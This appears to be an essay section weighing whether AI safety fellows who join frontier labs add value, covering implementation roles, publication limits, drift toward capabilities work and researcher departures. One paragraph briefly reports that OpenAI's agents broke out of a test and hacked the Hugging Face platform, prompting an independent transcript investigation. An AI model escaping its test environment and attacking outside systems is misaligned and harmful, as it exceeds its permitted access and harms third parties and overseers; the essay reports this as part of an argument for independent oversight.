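Employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that at frontier labs, researchers test new safety ideas and other people, mostly existing engineers, turn those ideas into production systems. One argument for lab jobs is that a fellow brings her method with her and builds it into the company's products, but this division of labor makes that harder.

The split has a practical reason. A change that makes a model produce less harmful text may also make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right, and engineers have to improve one of these qualities without damaging the others. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab, and it takes software skills that people usually build over years in industry. Former fellows are more likely to get research jobs, especially if they know a specific area well, such as evaluating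 language models.

She would then have to persuade other people to adopt her method. Being on the staff should still help, since she could test the method on unreleased models and answer the engineers' questions. Suppose there is a 30% chance they would adopt it if she worked there and a 20% chance if they had only her public paper. If the method is worth 50 units to the lab, hiring her adds 5 units through adoption. It would be a mistake to credit her hiring with the full 30%, or 15 units.

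Singh and Agrawal found that a company uses an inventor's earlier patents more after hiring the inventor, and that the inventor's own work accounts for almost half of the increase. The increase may be smaller for safety research if a lab's researchers can't build their own methods into products. It need not be zero, since Anthropic adopted rapid response after hiring the paper's first author.

Programs could try to prepare fellows for implementation jobs. Some of the people MATS interviewed suggested having fellows work on a large shared codebase, as engineers do in a company. But the organizations expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. There might be few junior jobs left by the time programs had trained fellows for them.

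### What a lab researcher can publish

Fellows usually produce public research. Once they join a lab, the company decides what they can publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how the work would look. He said the process affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on something they may not be allowed to release. A count of blocked papers would miss these projects because nobody wrote them up.

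*On closed-door AI safety research* gives several reasons why a lab might keep safety findings to itself. A finding might make models more capable as well as safer. The lab might discover a safety method, decide it costs too much to use, and not want critics to know about it. Or it might find a problem it can't yet fix. An unpublished method can still make that lab's own models safer, but other labs and government testers have to discover it for themselves.

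Employees at more than one company have complained of being silenced. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) says that at least two people left OpenAI amid accusations that it censored its own economic research. That wasn't safety research, but it shows that the problem can affect any finding a company dislikes. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they can say. The employees are bound by nondisclosure agreements, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

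Labs publish a lot of influential safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the leading US universities it tracked. A fellow who joins one of these labs may write papers that more people read. The same study found that most of the corporate work it reviewed examined how models perform without looking at how people use them, and that only academics were still studying ethics and bias. Moving researchers from universities to labs could therefore change which questions get studied, even if the number of papers stayed the same.

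Some people can negotiate what they can publish after joining a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains the terms he agreed before joining Anthropic to work on the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish freely on other topics, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says that being unable to do the public writing he wants to do would be a strong reason to leave. Carlsmith was already well known for his essays on AI risk, and a fellow looking for a first job has much less bargaining power.

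### Fewer people to check the labs

Carlsmith also considers the objection that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community. He thinks the concern is real, since this concentration could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticize the company, and take researchers away from places that need them more. He joined anyway, mainly because he thinks he can do this particular work better there than elsewhere. Few fellows could say the same about a general research job, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

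Universities, nonprofits and governments compete with labs for the same people, often with much less money. Transformer puts the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Some work also needs people who don't work for a lab. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR led an independent investigation. According to The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026), METR and Redwood Research analyzed more than 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. OpenAI's staff could have read the same transcripts, but people outside the company would have had less reason to trust their conclusions.

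But independent organizations also benefit from labs. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. This background can give an evaluator useful inside knowledge, but it can also make it look less independent.

### Drift after hiring

A fellow who joins a lab to work on safety may later move to capabilities. Kidd's figure of 3.7% suggests that few had done so by 2024, and he mentioned one alumnus who joined a capabilities team and then switched to safety as soon as they could. But the figure is based on very few people. With two late answers included, the 2024 survey found three of 74 alumni working on capabilities, and with a sample this small, the true share among similar alumni could be as high as 11%. The alumni surveyed had all been at MATS within the previous two or three years, so the survey couldn't show what people do after five years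 at a lab.

Job titles can also hide changes in what a researcher works on. She can stay on a safety team for years while the company steers her toward safety work that also helps sell its products. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and helped make chatbots into products that people would pay for.

Kidd also replied that mentors had rated 85% of the winter 2023–24 fellows at least 6 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. A 5 meant that a fellow was partly motivated by this but might change focus if it became too inconvenient. Another commenter objected that many of the mentors worked at labs themselves, so they were poor judges of whether wanting to work at a lab was a bad sign.

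Kidd then compared ratings from mentors at labs, which averaged 7.3, with ratings from other mentors, which averaged 8.0. Of the fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. He thought the lab mentors were probably both stricter and working with more fellows of this kind, while the commenter found the second explanation much more likely. If the commenter is right, the fellows best placed to get lab jobs are also the most likely to drift. Checking this would require ratings from after the fellows were hired, which nobody in the exchange had.

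Pay may also affect people's judgment. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would accept shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that the company should stop training or releasing a model.

Employees can also influence the lab. One commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that people in an organization tend to converge on shared beliefs, so a lab with many worried employees will end up more cautious than one without them. The commenter saw this as a reason to take even capabilities jobs, since somebody less concerned would otherwise have them. Ellen answered that a company is more than the people in it, because it competes for profit and can replace employees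 who get in the way. A junior hire is easier to replace than most, so this influence probably takes years to build.

### People who leave

MATS's published survey results describe what alumni were doing when they answered, so they can't show who had joined a lab and left. They also don't go back far. In the 2025 survey, the earliest cohort with separate results had finished the main program about two years earlier, and only 10 people from it answered.

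Two departures from Google DeepMind in 2026 show what such data might contain. Josh Engels left its safety team for METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He had enjoyed the job, but The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that he moved because he thinks the stakes are so high, and that he wants more organizations to hold AI companies accountable. Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on safety there, publicly warned about AI when he resigned. *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post* (Wu, 2026) reports that he now works for BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety.

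The news reports don't mention whether either man had been a fellow. They also don't show how common such moves are, because a researcher who quietly leaves a safety team for a capabilities job doesn't make the news.

Moves like these make a lab job harder to value, because some of its benefit may appear at the next employer. Suppose a researcher can do work worth 8 units a year at a nonprofit, or 10 units a year if she first spends two years at a lab. At the lab she adds only 1 unit a year, because the runner-up for the job was almost as good. Over those two years the nonprofit loses 16 units and the lab gains 2, a net loss of 14. At 2 extra units a year, she needs seven years at the nonprofit to make up the difference.
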